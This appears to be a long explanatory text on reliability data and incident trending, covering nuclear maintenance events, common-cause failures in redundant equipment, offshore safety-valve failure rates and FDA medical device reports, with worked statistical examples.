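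An alert only starts an inquiry. At one plant, a mechanic repacking a cooling-water pump found that he had only eight of the twelve packing rings it needed. His supervisor had checked the order form but not the parts. The database showed that missing parts had delayed the return of safety-related equipment 12 times in three months, and other equipment 32 times. The delays involved most of the plant's supervisors. Staff cuts had left them with timekeeping, personnel records and training schedules, so they no longer had time to check parts. The plant reduced their paperwork and disciplined nobody.

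The IAEA chose each of the guide's cases because something had gone wrong, then looked back for warnings. At one plant, operators testing one train of a safety system worked in the other train's cabinet and set off an emergency start. The plant then found 27 earlier slips in six weeks, including four tests on the wrong equipment. At the plant with the breached airlock, poor procedures had contributed to 35 of about 300 events in two years. When a category accounts for 12% of all events, someone looking back will find warnings in it for almost any accident. To show that trending would have helped, the IAEA would also need to count the plants that had similar clusters but no accident.

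### False alarms

Suppose 20 reactors pool their records and each expects 0.1 events of a certain kind per month, so that together they expect two. Under the Poisson assumption, the chance of seven or more in one month is

P(X ≥ 7) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5! + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.0045

A coding scheme with many components and causes can easily have 200 categories. If each has a 0.0045 chance of reaching seven events in a month when nothing has changed, the analyst can expect 200 × 0.0045 = 0.9 false alarms a month. Seven events in one category are therefore weaker evidence of a change than they would seem to someone watching only that category.

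A higher alert level reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. The last column of the table is based on an assumed fourfold rise in the true rate, to an expected eight events a month across the pool.

| Alert level | Chance of a false alarm in one category | False alarms per month in 200 categories | Chance of an alarm in a month after a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.053 | 10.5 | 90% |
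| 7 or more | 0.0045 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 9 or more | 0.00024 | 0.05 | 41% |

The first row corresponds to the IAEA's limit of two standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the limit is 2 + 2√2 ≈ 4.8. With 200 categories, an analyst who followed this rule would investigate about ten false alarms each month.

A rise in events is much harder to detect at a single reactor than in the pool. Two events in a month at one reactor are about as unlikely as seven across twenty, so alert levels set at those counts produce false alarms at about the same rate. After a fourfold rise, however, the chance of an alarm in a given month is only 6% for the single reactor, compared with 69% for the pool.

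Waiting a month before fully investigating a minor category is an easy safeguard against false alarms. Chance alone would produce two alarms in a row in the same category about once in 50,000 tries, whereas a real fourfold rise would produce a second alarm 69% of the time. Waiting is a poor idea if events in the category could lead directly to an accident. Real events cluster, as the Horizon cases did, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table suggests.

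### The study of 921 maintenance events

*Events Related to Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (Ballesteros, 2016) summarises a large study of pooled maintenance records by the European Clearinghouse. The Clearinghouse is a network of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its analysts searched four databases for the years 2002 to 2013: the IRS, the US Licensee Event Reports, and the national databases of France and Germany. About 30% of the events in a typical database involve maintenance, which was too many to examine closely, so the analysts kept only those in which maintenance was a direct or root cause. They searched by keyword, read each report the search returned, and selected 921.

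Each event was classified by plant status, type of maintenance, method of detection, affected system, affected component, direct cause, root causes, corrective actions, and effect on safety. Periodic maintenance accounted for 47% of the events. Valves were the affected component in 33%, and electric power components in 23%. The most common root causes were incorrectly performed maintenance (27%), deficient procedures or documents (19%), and deficient management or organisation (17%).

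The national figures behind these averages differ widely. Deficient procedures accounted for 29% of root causes in the US data, 15% in France and 11% in Germany. Incorrectly performed maintenance accounted for about 16% in the US and two to three times that share in the other two countries. Ballesteros took this to mean that French and German procedures were in better order. The analysts may also have classified similar events differently. When a mechanic makes a mistake with a vague instruction, one investigator may blame the instruction and another the mechanic. The two causes together come to 45% in the US and between 43% and 63% in France and Germany, so the totals differ less than the separate shares. The study includes one clear example of different classification, in which the German analysts coded every event with a replaced component as planned maintenance, whether or not the old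 part had been behaving abnormally.

The percentage reported for a cause also depends on whether it is a share of events or of root causes. *Maintenance-related events*, a summary in Nuclear Engineering International of an earlier Clearinghouse study, covers 85 events from 60 IRS reports and reports deficient procedures in 53 of the events (62%). The analysts had assigned 240 root causes to the 85 events, an average of 2.8 each, so deficient procedures make up 22% of the causes, close to the 19% in the later study's IRS data.

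The study has little direct information on latent failures. Method of detection was one of the nine groups, and its categories included in-service inspection and surveillance, but neither the summary nor the journal version, *Maintenance related events in nuclear power stations* (Ballesteros, Sanda and colleagues, 2017), gives figures for it. The nearest substitute is the effect on safety, which was only potential in 57% of events. These probably include many faults in equipment that nobody had yet needed. The recommendations also describe latent failures without using the term. For example, old grease hardens and stiffens a valve, or one of the several hundred plugs in a reactor's steam generator tubes comes loose. Ballesteros and colleagues advise periodic camera inspections to check that the plugs are in place.

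Deficient testing after maintenance made up only 4.4% of root causes in the IRS events, but this figure may understate its importance. A missed test seldom creates a fault but can leave one undetected, and analysts who ask what caused an event are likely to name whatever created the fault. In the earlier study, which had a category for testing and surveillance programmes, deficiencies in these programmes contributed to 33% of events.

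### Ranking groups of events

Analysts still have to decide which of the many categories to investigate first. Šimić developed a method that scores each category on seven indexes:

- its share of all events
- its trend over the years
- the shutdown time that its events caused
- the number of components affected, with extra weight for shared causes
- safety relevance
- the share of especially severe types of event
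- the share of especially serious consequences

The trend index starts with the slope k of a straight line through the yearly counts, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

trend = arctan(k)/π + ½

A flat trend scores 0.5. The method then rescales the indexes, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. To set the weights, an expert compares the indexes in pairs and judges how much more important one is than the other. Frequency has the lowest weight, about 0.05, and trend has 0.11. The highest weight is 0.28, which Šimić assigns to shutdown time in the text but to consequences in the results table.

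For the 1,453 US reports, the method ranked normal operations first among activities and routine testing second. Mechanical components scored 0.87 and electrical components 0.59. When Šimić raised and lowered each weight by a third, only six of the top 20 categories changed position within their groups, so the ranking is fairly robust to disagreement over the weights.

The method is less robust in other respects. The slope is in events per year, so an increase of one event a year scores 0.75 whether the category had two events or two hundred. The method also does not adjust for exposure. The activity code covers what staff were doing when the event "occurred or detected", so it groups faults that a test caused with old faults that a test revealed. Four experts spent about eight months of work in total coding the reports, and Šimić did not check whether they coded consistently. They split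 most years between them by quarter, so an apparent seasonal change in causes could reflect a change of coder.

### When a rising count means better reporting

As in aviation, a rise in a nuclear plant's event counts may only reflect a greater willingness to report, so analysts need other evidence, such as when and where the rise began. If it began in every department in the month when managers introduced a new form, the form is the likely cause. A rise confined to one workshop, with no change in the forms or codes, is more likely to be real. Analysts can also check who reported the events. One of the IAEA's indicators is the percentage of human errors that are self-reported. If self-reports make up most of the increase, people have probably become more willing to report.

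Another check is to compare minor events with events that a plant can hardly avoid reporting, such as automatic shutdowns. If minor events rise by half and the serious ones stay level, better reporting is the more plausible explanation. But a single plant has too few serious events for this comparison. If a plant averages six a year, a real 50% rise would bring the average to nine, but the plant has about a 15% chance of nine or more in a given year even if nothing has changed. Across twenty such plants, the same rise would be from 120 to 180, which would almost never happen by chance. The comparison also assumes that both kinds of event have the same causes.

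Falling counts need the same scrutiny. After a series of errors with control rods, one plant described in the IAEA guide trained its staff to check their own work and increased supervision. The number of events with poor self-checking as a cause then fell by half. The training may well have worked, but it may also have made staff less willing to admit that they had not checked their work.

Scheduled tests avoid much of this difficulty. A plant that tests a pump every month knows how many tests it has run and how many the pump failed, and the result depends far less on whether someone decides to report it. The IAEA therefore recommends recording how each latent failure was found and who found it. If failures per test stay steady while reports from staff double, the equipment has probably not deteriorated.

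## Shared faults in redundant equipment

Nuclear plants install redundant copies of their safety equipment so that a single failure does not disable a safety function. Suppose a plant has four water-level sensors, and an emergency pump starts when any two of them detect low water. If each sensor has a 0.01 chance of being faulty, and the faults are independent, the chance that three or more are faulty is about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. But if an engineer writes the wrong set point into the calibration procedure, technicians will introduce the same error into one sensor after another, and the pump will not start when the water runs low. The chance of such an error in the procedure is probably much higher than four in a million.

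Routine tests can miss a common-cause failure like this one. A technician who checks a sensor against the wrong set point will see it pass. The NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* lists a study of 59 events, including some in which existing tests failed to reveal impaired components.

Common-cause failures are too rare at a single plant to estimate their frequency from that plant's records alone. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, estimate about 0.01 events a year, including partial failures, for each group of similar components in one system at one plant. The ICDE records cover 209,430 group-years, in which all the redundant components in a group failed together 173 times, or about once in 1,200 group-years. At that rate, a plant with 20 such groups would average one complete failure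 in about 60 years.

### The US database and ICDE

Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, maintains the US common-cause failure database for the NRC. Its staff use Licensee Event Reports and the equipment failure reports that all US nuclear plants send to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. St. Germain (2014), in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*, listed the conditions for including an event:

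- At least two components failed, degraded, or had a defect that would have made them fail on demand.
- They failed close enough together in time to put the safety function in doubt.
- They had a shared cause and something that linked them to it.
- The failures were inside the defined boundary of the component.

The first condition allows latent failures to be included. One engineer codes each record and a second checks it. Twice a year the software also picks a random sample for independent review. The laboratory publishes its estimates, but only NRC staff and members of the Institute can request access to the database.

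Several countries started ICDE in 1994 because even national records often contained too few events. Its nine current members, including the United States, operate 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total. To see other countries' records for a type of component, a member must submit all of its own for the same period. For example, a country that submits all its diesel generator records from 1990 to 2010 can see every member's diesel generator records for those years, however few events it had.

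Members must also formally declare that their data are complete, and they record how long they observed each group and how many independent failures it had. ICDE therefore has the exposure figures that voluntary aviation reports lack. But the declaration covers only the events found under a country's own rules.

### Coding an event

ICDE accepts events in which at least two components were impaired, even if none had failed completely. The coding guidelines in the NEA's *International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE)* (2012) have separate fields for what happened to each component and for what the components had in common.

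Suppose the plant with the wrong set point calibrates one sensor a month, in rotation. After technicians have used the new procedure on three sensors, a test with real water during the annual overhaul reveals the error. A coder could record the event as follows.

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed population | 4 | Sensors subject to the faulty procedure |
| Impairment | C, C, C, W | Three had failed completely; one was working |
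| Root cause | P | Inadequate procedure |
| Coupling factor | OMP | Same maintenance or test procedure |
| Shared cause factor | High | Coder believes one cause explains all three failures |
| Time factor | High | Failures arose within one test cycle |
| Detection | TA | Test during annual overhaul |
| Latent time | 75, 45 and 15 days | Time from each faulty calibration to discovery |

The root cause is the reason a component failed, and the coupling factor is the reason the others failed in the same way. Coupling factors fall into three broad groups: hardware, such as a common design or manufacturing defect; operation, such as a common procedure, test schedule or maintenance crew; and environment, such as an overheated room. Correcting the set point removes this root cause. Assigning different technicians to different sensors weakens the coupling and might limit the damage from the next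 error.

ICDE would classify the example as a partial common-cause failure, because one sensor still worked. The pump needed signals from two sensors, so the plant had lost the safety function anyway. ICDE uses "complete" and "partial" to describe only how many components failed.

Coders must enter the date each fault was detected, but its latent time, the period it lay dormant, is optional. If nobody knows when a fault began, the coder enters the earliest possible date, which by default is the date of the previous test. This default makes the latent time too short if that test could not have revealed the fault, so coders have to consider what the test covered.

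The time factor can also depend on when faults began. In one NEA example, temporary strainers were left in several pipes after a plant's commissioning, and staff found them during refuelling outages a year apart. Coders rate the time factor as high because the errors happened close together, at commissioning.

### Estimating the chance of a double failure

The alpha-factor method uses the proportions of failure events that involve one component, two components, and so on. Suppose a pool of records from pairs of pumps contains 90 single failures and 3 double failures. Then

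α₁ = 90/93 ≈ 0.968 and α₂ = 3/93 ≈ 0.032

Each double failure involves two components, so 6 of the 96 component failures are shared:

shared fraction = 2α₂ / (α₁ + 2α₂) = 6/96 = 0.0625

If each pump has a total failure probability of 0.01, which analysts estimate from records of individual components, the two probabilities are

both fail from a shared cause = 0.0625 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

both fail independently = (0.9375 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009

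The shared cause is about seven times as likely to disable both pumps as two independent failures are. Adding the second pump reduces the chance of losing the function from 0.01 to about 0.0007, a fourteenfold improvement. If the pumps were fully independent, the improvement would be a hundredfold.

This calculation assumes that staff test both pumps on the same occasion. Some plants stagger the tests, testing one pump at a time and checking the other only if the first fails. Each occasion then involves half as many pump tests, so the same counts give a shared fraction of 3/93, and the estimate falls to about 0.0003. ICDE therefore records the test scheme for each group.

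The estimate also rests on only three events. Under the Poisson assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of events is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the probability of a shared failure could be anywhere from 0.00014 to 0.0016. With ten times as much data and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 0.0004 to 0.0009.

### Partial failures and uncertain causes

Only 440 of the 2,197 ICDE events involved the complete failure of two or more components. To use the others, analysts convert the coders' judgements into weights. The usual values, which come from the NRC, are:

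| Weight | Impairment | Shared cause factor | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete failure | High | High |
| 0.5 | Degraded | Medium | Medium |
| 0.1 | Incipient | Low | Low |

An incipient impairment is a defect that would get worse without repair, such as a small leak from a pump's packing.

Suppose one pump fails completely and the other runs with an overheated bearing, which coders would call degraded. They have medium confidence in a shared cause, and the two problems appeared in the same test cycle. The event then counts as

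1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 double failures

The remaining weight goes to single failures and here adds up to one. If all three double failures in the earlier example had these codes, the pool would have 0.75 double failures and 93 single ones. The estimated probability of a shared failure would fall from 0.0006 to 0.00016, even with the same number of events.

These weights are conventions, and no measurements show that a degraded pump fails half the time. Chatri and colleagues reported that ICDE's draft guidance on estimation found no grounds to recommend other values.

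The NEA tells coders to assume complete failure if a report describes the damage vaguely, and a high shared cause factor if it contains no information about causes. Both rules err on the side of safety, but they can make a plant that writes careless reports appear to have more common-cause failures than one that investigates thoroughly.

Even a detailed report can leave the cause in doubt. In one of the NEA's examples, two check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, were sticking. The report listed the cause as wear in one valve and misalignment in the other, which would normally suggest independent failures. But the maintenance instructions were inadequate, and misalignment can cause wear. Two people may have written the descriptions, one naming the cause and the other the symptom. The NEA rates the shared cause factor as medium. In another example, one pump had a loose fitting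 and another had a missing ferrule, a small sealing ring. Poor training might explain both, but the NEA considers this highly speculative and rates the factor as low. A medium rating would multiply the event's weight by five.

Second reviewers and written examples reduce these disagreements. Seven participants tried out an early US classification system, and *Study of common cause failures. Phase I* described the results as very encouraging. However, agreement among coders does not make up for missing information. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, warned that an event report may give only the immediate cause, and that coders have difficulty choosing a single cause for each failure. It suggested using broader categories, or allowing several causes with a weight for each. Weights would preserve more information about each failure, but coders would also have to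 estimate them.

### Emergency diesel generators

Diesel generators power a nuclear plant's safety equipment when the outside supply fails. They have one of the highest rates of common-cause failure in ICDE. The last column of the table shows the number of complete failures divided by the group-years that Chatri and colleagues reported.

| Component | All events | Complete failures | Group-years | Complete failures per 1,000 group-years |
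|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 5.0 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 1.2 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 32,497 | 0.3 |
| Control rod drives | 189 | 4 | 7,780 | 0.5 |

Pumps have more events than diesels, but over five times the exposure. Diesel generators may have a higher rate partly because they have many parts that can fail. The table does not show whether shared causes account for a larger share of failures in diesels than in pumps, because that comparison also requires the number of independent failures.

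One ICDE study examined 143 events, each affecting every diesel generator in the exposed group. The whole database contains only about a quarter as many complete diesel failures, so in most of these events at least one generator must have been only degraded or in the early stages of a problem. According to the NEA, the study identified possible improvements in design, maintenance, testing and management.

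Across all components, human actions in design or operation were the most common causes of complete failures, ahead of manufacturing defects. Another ICDE study, of 142 events with signs of a poor safety culture, attributed about 77% of them to the actions of plant staff or to inadequate procedures. That percentage is a poor guide to common-cause failures in general, because the analysts had selected events that pointed to organisational problems. The study recommended having different people test and maintain the redundant components, since one crew with one procedure can repeat a mistake on all of them.

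Digital control equipment has produced only ten ICDE events, but half were complete failures, compared with 8% of all ICDE events. Identical software can contain the same fault in every copy. The same concern applies to AI products that share one base model. The ten events come from just 59 group-years, which is too little exposure to estimate a reliable rate, so ICDE's members plan to use them mainly for qualitative lessons.

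### Using events from other plants

An analyst estimating the risk at one plant has to decide which events from elsewhere could happen there. Some involve parts that the plant's risk model treats separately, and the analyst must leave those out. Others depend on a design or maintenance practice that the plant does not have.

Using different designs removes only some of the causes that can make redundant equipment fail together. The NRC pools failure data for diesel generators from several manufacturers, including Fairbanks Morse and General Motors. It acknowledges that treating generators of significantly different designs as one common-cause group may overstate the risk of them failing together, because they are less likely to share a design fault. But the NRC keeps them in the same group because they will probably still have similar surroundings and maintenance practices.

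Plants can also have different numbers of redundant components. Suppose an event disabled both pumps at one plant, and an analyst wants to apply it to a plant with four. If the cause would disable every pump exposed to it, called a lethal shock, the event counts as a failure of all four. If it disables each pump independently with a probability of 0.5, the two additional pumps would both fail in only a quarter of cases. The original record covers only two pumps, so the analyst has to work out from the description of the event which assumption fits better.

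Countries also have different thresholds for reporting minor impairments, which affects event counts much more than estimates of double failure. Two incipient impairments with a high shared cause factor and a high time factor have a weight of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so a hundred such events add as much to the estimate as one complete double failure.

Chatri and colleagues described two trial estimates based on ICDE data, one for diesel generators and one for centrifugal pumps. The analysts had to discard some groups and events that did not apply, and the underlying rates still differed significantly in some of the remaining data. The resulting estimates were similar to published German and Nordic values, but Germany, Sweden and Finland all contribute to ICDE, so both sets of figures may be based partly on the same events.

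## Offshore safety equipment and failures found only by testing

An emergency shutdown valve on an oil platform may stay open for a year or more while oil and gas flow through it. It must close if gas leaks or a fire starts. If it seizes open, production continues as usual and nobody on the platform can see the fault. Similarly, a gas detector that has lost its sensitivity can show the same zero reading as a working detector in clean air. The crew learns of such faults when a technician tests the equipment or when it fails in an emergency.

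The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate started the Offshore Reliability Data project, OREDA, in 1981 to collect data on safety equipment. According to OREDA's own history, oil companies took it over in 1983 and later extended it to production equipment in general. The trade magazine Offshore (2020) reported that by 2020 OREDA had data from almost 300 installations, including 43,000 failure records and 80,000 maintenance records for more than 18,000 pieces of equipment.

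Only member companies and their contractors can use the full database. Everyone else has to rely on selected statistics, which OREDA printed in handbooks until 2015 and now sells online. Some of the published figures were already old when they appeared. Members had collected less data than before on topside equipment, which sits above the water, so OREDA added data from 1993 to 1999 from the previous edition to the 2009 handbook.

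### From a work order to a coded failure

OREDA's work on common definitions led to the international standard ISO 14224. ISO (2016) requires companies to collect data on equipment, its failures and its maintenance. It also defines which parts count as belonging to each type of equipment. This matters for equipment such as level transmitters, which measure how much liquid is in a tank. If one company counts a blocked connection to the tank as a transmitter failure and another counts it as a piping failure, their transmitters will appear to have different failure rates even if they are identical.

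A technician who finds a fault writes a notification in the company's maintenance system, which usually leads to a work order for the repair. The notification has a free-text description and fields for the detection method and the failure mode, which is what the equipment did wrong, such as failing to close or closing without a signal. A failure is dangerous and undetected if it prevents the component from performing its safety function and automatic diagnostics do not detect it, according to a simplified classification by Lundteigen (2019), an engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

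| What was wrong | How it came to light | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valve did not close | Functional test | Dangerous undetected |
| Something blocked the beam of a gas detector | Immediate alarm | Dangerous detected |
| Shutdown valve closed without a signal | Production stopped | Safe |
| Shutdown valve closed, but more slowly than before and still within its time limit | Functional test | Degraded |

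A dangerous undetected failure is a latent failure of a component. "Undetected" means only that automatic diagnostics did not detect the failure, so it keeps this label after a technician finds it. ISO 14224 also grades failures by severity as critical, degraded or incipient, which correspond roughly to ICDE's complete, degraded and incipient impairments.

The same fault can belong to different classes on different equipment. If a valve needs hydraulic pressure to close, loss of that pressure is dangerous. If the pressure holds the valve open against a spring, its loss closes the valve, which is safe but stops production. A small leak through a closed valve is dangerous only if the valve has to meet a leakage limit. An analyst therefore needs to know how the installation uses the valve, but this information is often missing from the notification.

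Diagnostics strongly affect how many failures stay hidden. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, estimate that level transmitters have 6.3 dangerous failures per million hours, of which diagnostics detect 70%, leaving 1.9 undetected. Position switches have 1.2 dangerous failures per million hours, but diagnostics detect 5% of them, leaving 1.1. Level transmitters have about five times as many dangerous failures as position switches, but less than twice as many undetected ones.

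### How long a dead valve stays dead

Suppose technicians test a valve every τ hours, and dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ. If λτ is small, it is approximately the chance that the valve fails between one test and the next. The failure is equally likely to happen early or late in the interval, so the valve will on average have been dead for τ/2 by the time of the next test. The expected dead time per interval is therefore λτ × τ/2. Dividing by the length of the interval gives the fraction of time for which the valve is unavailable:

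unavailability ≈ λτ / 2

This is also the chance that the valve will not work in an emergency that occurs at a random moment. Engineers call it the average probability of failure on demand.

If a pool of records contains 12 dangerous undetected failures in 6 million component-hours, the rate is 2 per million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so with a yearly test

unavailability ≈ 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

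The average valve is out of action about 0.9% of the time, or 77 hours a year. In a given year, about 2% of the valves account for all of this downtime and are out of action for about six months on average, while the other 98% have none. Testing every six months would halve the average downtime.

With only 12 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1.0 to 3.5 per million hours, so the unavailability could be between 0.5% and 1.5%.

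Barros and Lefebvre (2017) list a constant failure rate and perfect repair among the usual assumptions behind such formulas. A constant rate means an old valve is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. If valves wear out, the formula underestimates the unavailability of the oldest ones. Slow repair matters less, because a three-day repair after each failure would add only 0.000002 × 72 ≈ 0.00014 to the unavailability, and the crew would know the valve was out of action and could take precautions.

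The assumption that a test reveals every failure is more doubtful. To avoid stopping production, technicians sometimes move a shutdown valve only part of the way, in a partial stroke test. This can show that the valve is not stuck, but not that it closes fully and seals. Engineers call the fraction of dangerous undetected failures that a test reveals its proof test coverage, c. The remaining failures stay hidden until a complete test, which takes place at a longer interval T:

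unavailability ≈ c × λτ/2 + (1 − c) × λT/2

Suppose the yearly test reveals 80% of failures and a complete test every ten years reveals the rest. The unavailability is then 0.8 × 0.0088 + 0.2 × 0.088 ≈ 2.5%, nearly three times the figure for a perfect yearly test. The failures that the yearly test misses account for about 70% of this unavailability, because a valve with such a fault could pass nine yearly tests in a row.

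### What SINTEF found in the notifications

For the 2021 handbook, equipment experts and operating staff manually classified about 30,000 notifications and work orders from 54 facilities, mostly offshore and in Norway, run by seven companies. This was part of PDS, a long-running programme on safety systems, and APOS, a newer project that aims to automate some of the work. In *Technical Language Processing for Efficient Classification of Failure Events*, Ottermo, Håbrekke and colleagues (2021) estimated that the classification took about four years of labour.

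The experts had to read the text because the codes were unreliable. In an internal study of one offshore facility over six months, more than half the notifications had "other" or "unknown" as the failure mode. Technicians did not always know the categories on the list or what they meant.

Missing codes can make equipment look safer than it is. Suppose technicians had filed half of the 12 failures in the earlier example under "other", and an analyst counted only the coded ones. The estimated rate would fall to 1 per million hours. The operator might then decide to test every two years, expecting an unavailability of 0.9%, but the true figure would be about 1.8%.

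Experts who read the same text can still disagree about how a valve failed. At a workshop, 20 people with experience of safety equipment marked the failure modes in the same 25 notifications about shutdown valves. Agreement averaged 41% and ranged from 13% to 68% for individual notifications. These figures understate how far the experts agreed, because two people who chose the same failure mode could still count as disagreeing if they highlighted different numbers of words. But some of the disagreement was about what had happened. One notification read only "valve does not move", which could mean that the valve had failed to open or failed to close. Another mentioned an alarm on closing time. Some participants thought the valve had closed when it should not have, which is a safe failure. Others thought it had not closed fully or had closed too slowly, which are both dangerous failures.

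APOS proposed shorter lists, with five detection methods instead of the eleven in ISO 14224, and different failure modes for each type of equipment. It also suggested removing the options "other" and "unknown". That would leave fewer gaps in the records, but technicians who don't know what happened would have to guess, and analysts couldn't tell the guesses from the other entries. One workshop participant had the better idea of having the software show a question while the technician is still typing, such as whether the valve failed to close or failed to open.

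How a failure was detected matters as much as the failure mode, but Selvik and Abrahamsen (2017) noted in *How to classify failures when collecting data for safety-instrumented systems* that this information is often hard to obtain from the data companies collect. Counting only failed tests does not fully solve the problem. The Norwegian regulator's figures come mainly from functional tests, and according to the SINTEF handbook, they may be too optimistic for equipment such as valves and fire doors because people also discover failures between tests.

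### Nine facilities and one average

The handbook estimates 1.9 dangerous undetected failures per million hours for level transmitters, nearly double the 1.0 in the 2013 edition. SINTEF attributes the increase mainly to more data and the difficulty of measuring level. Some transmitters, for example, calculate the level from an assumed average liquid density and give wrong readings when the density changes. The estimate combines 57 failures at nine facilities with very different records. The last column of the table shows how many failures each facility would have had at the pooled rate.

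| Facility | Failures | Million hours | Failures per million hours | Expected failures at the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.95 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| D | 4 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| O | 12 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| R | 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| S | 1 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| T | 2 | 0.28 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| U | 18 | 14 | 1.3 | 26.2 |

A pooled average can hide a bad installation. Oil & Gas Journal's *PIPELINE FAILURE RATES-1* (2006) makes this objection about pipelines. Adding more kilometres of pipe reduces the statistical uncertainty in the average failure rate, but this helps only if the pipelines are similar. If they are not, an operator who relies on the average may give priority to the wrong maintenance. The article recommends testing whether the systems could plausibly share one failure rate before combining them. For k systems, where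 system i had Nᵢ failures and would have had Eᵢ at the pooled rate, the test statistic is

LR = 2 × sum of Nᵢ ln(Nᵢ / Eᵢ)

For the nine facilities this comes to about 18. If all nine had the same true rate, it would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time, so their rates probably differ. The test is approximate with counts this small, but a standard correction only lowers the result to about 17, still above 15.5.

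Without pooling, each facility would have too little data. Facility T has the highest rate, but this is based on two failures, and a facility of its size would have two or more about 10% of the time even at the pooled rate. OREDA uses multi-sample estimates, which are a compromise between pooling the data and treating each facility separately. The analyst assumes that each installation has its own failure rate and that these rates vary around a common mean. Lindqvist (2020), in *TMA4275 LIFETIME ANALYSIS*, describes such a model, with a gamma distribution for the spread.

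The analyst first compares the variation between installations with what chance alone would produce. If chance explains all of it, each installation counts in proportion to its operating hours, as in an ordinary pool. The more the installations differ beyond chance, the more equally the analyst weights them, so that one large installation cannot dominate the result. In the level transmitter data, facilities A and U have two-thirds of the hours and the two lowest rates, so a multi-sample calculation raises the mean from 1.9 to about 2.6 per million hours.

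The range also becomes wider. The handbook's 90% confidence interval for the pooled rate, 1.5 to 2.4, describes how precisely SINTEF knows the average. The multi-sample calculation suggests that 90% of installations have rates between about 1.1 and 4.7. With a yearly test, the transmitters would be unavailable about 0.5% of the time at the lower end of this range and 2.1% at the upper end. An engineer designing a new platform does not know where in the range the platform's rate will fall, so the wider range is the better one to use.

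The same model can improve the estimate for an existing installation by combining its own record with the pooled data. Facility T's estimated rate falls from 7.2 to about 3.2, because two failures are weak evidence that it is unusual. Facility O has a much longer record, so its estimated rate falls only from 3.6 to about 3.3. The two estimates are then about equal, although T's raw rate was twice O's.

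A statistical model cannot account for failures that analysts removed before the calculation. At facility O, SINTEF excluded seven failures of displacer transmitters, which measure level with a float-like body, because they were repeats or had a shared cause. Including them would raise the facility's rate from 3.6 to about 5.8. Displacers have the lowest rate in the handbook, with 0.7 failures per million hours, compared with 3.2 for transmitters that measure differential pressure. SINTEF suggests this is because companies often use displacers in simple storage tanks. With the seven failures included, however, the displacer rate would be about 2.4, not far from the other types.

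A general estimate can reasonably leave out repeated failures if other platforms do not share their cause, but the operator of facility O needs to know about all 19 failures. *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations* (2021), based on the same notifications, discusses how to treat repeating failures and "bad actors", and distinguishes the data needed to design a system from the data needed to follow up one in operation. A pooled database can serve both uses if it keeps the failures left out of the general estimate and marks them as repeats.

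## Medical device reports and what they show about AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, collects reports of device failures in a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), but does not receive reports of how often the same devices were used without trouble. An oil company can count its shutdown valves and knows how long each has been in service, but the FDA rarely has such figures for an insulin pump or a program that reads heart scans. Analysts who search MAUDE for latent failures therefore have to work without failure rates.

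### Who must report, and what a record contains

Hospitals have narrower duties than manufacturers, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

| Who learns of the event | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA |
| Importer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer |
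| Hospital, clinic or nursing home | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty to report |

Doctors, patients and members of the public can also report voluntarily. Manufacturers must report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The rule therefore covers some near misses and some latent failures that a technician finds before they hurt anyone. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report after learning of an event. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the limit is five days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

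Each record has a code for the device problem, a code for the effect on the patient, and a written description. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* also lists fields for the dates when the event occurred, the manufacturer became aware of it, and the FDA received the report. For a manufacturing defect, the date of manufacture can show when the fault was introduced. But a software update can also introduce a fault, and the list has no field for the date of an update or the software version. This is a serious gap for AI devices. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software version updates.

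The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow changes over time or compare devices, partly because many events go unreported. Data on how often devices are used is also missing, and sales figures would not fully replace it, since one hospital may use a scanner fifty times a day and another may keep the same model as a spare.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a database, AEMS, to replace MAUDE and several others. The FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May, but UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late* described the move as still under way in October. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), noted that reporting duties had not changed, so AEMS will have no more information on exposure than MAUDE. AEMS will make products easier to compare, though, and Morgan Lewis expects some outsiders to misinterpret the results.

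### Late and bundled reports

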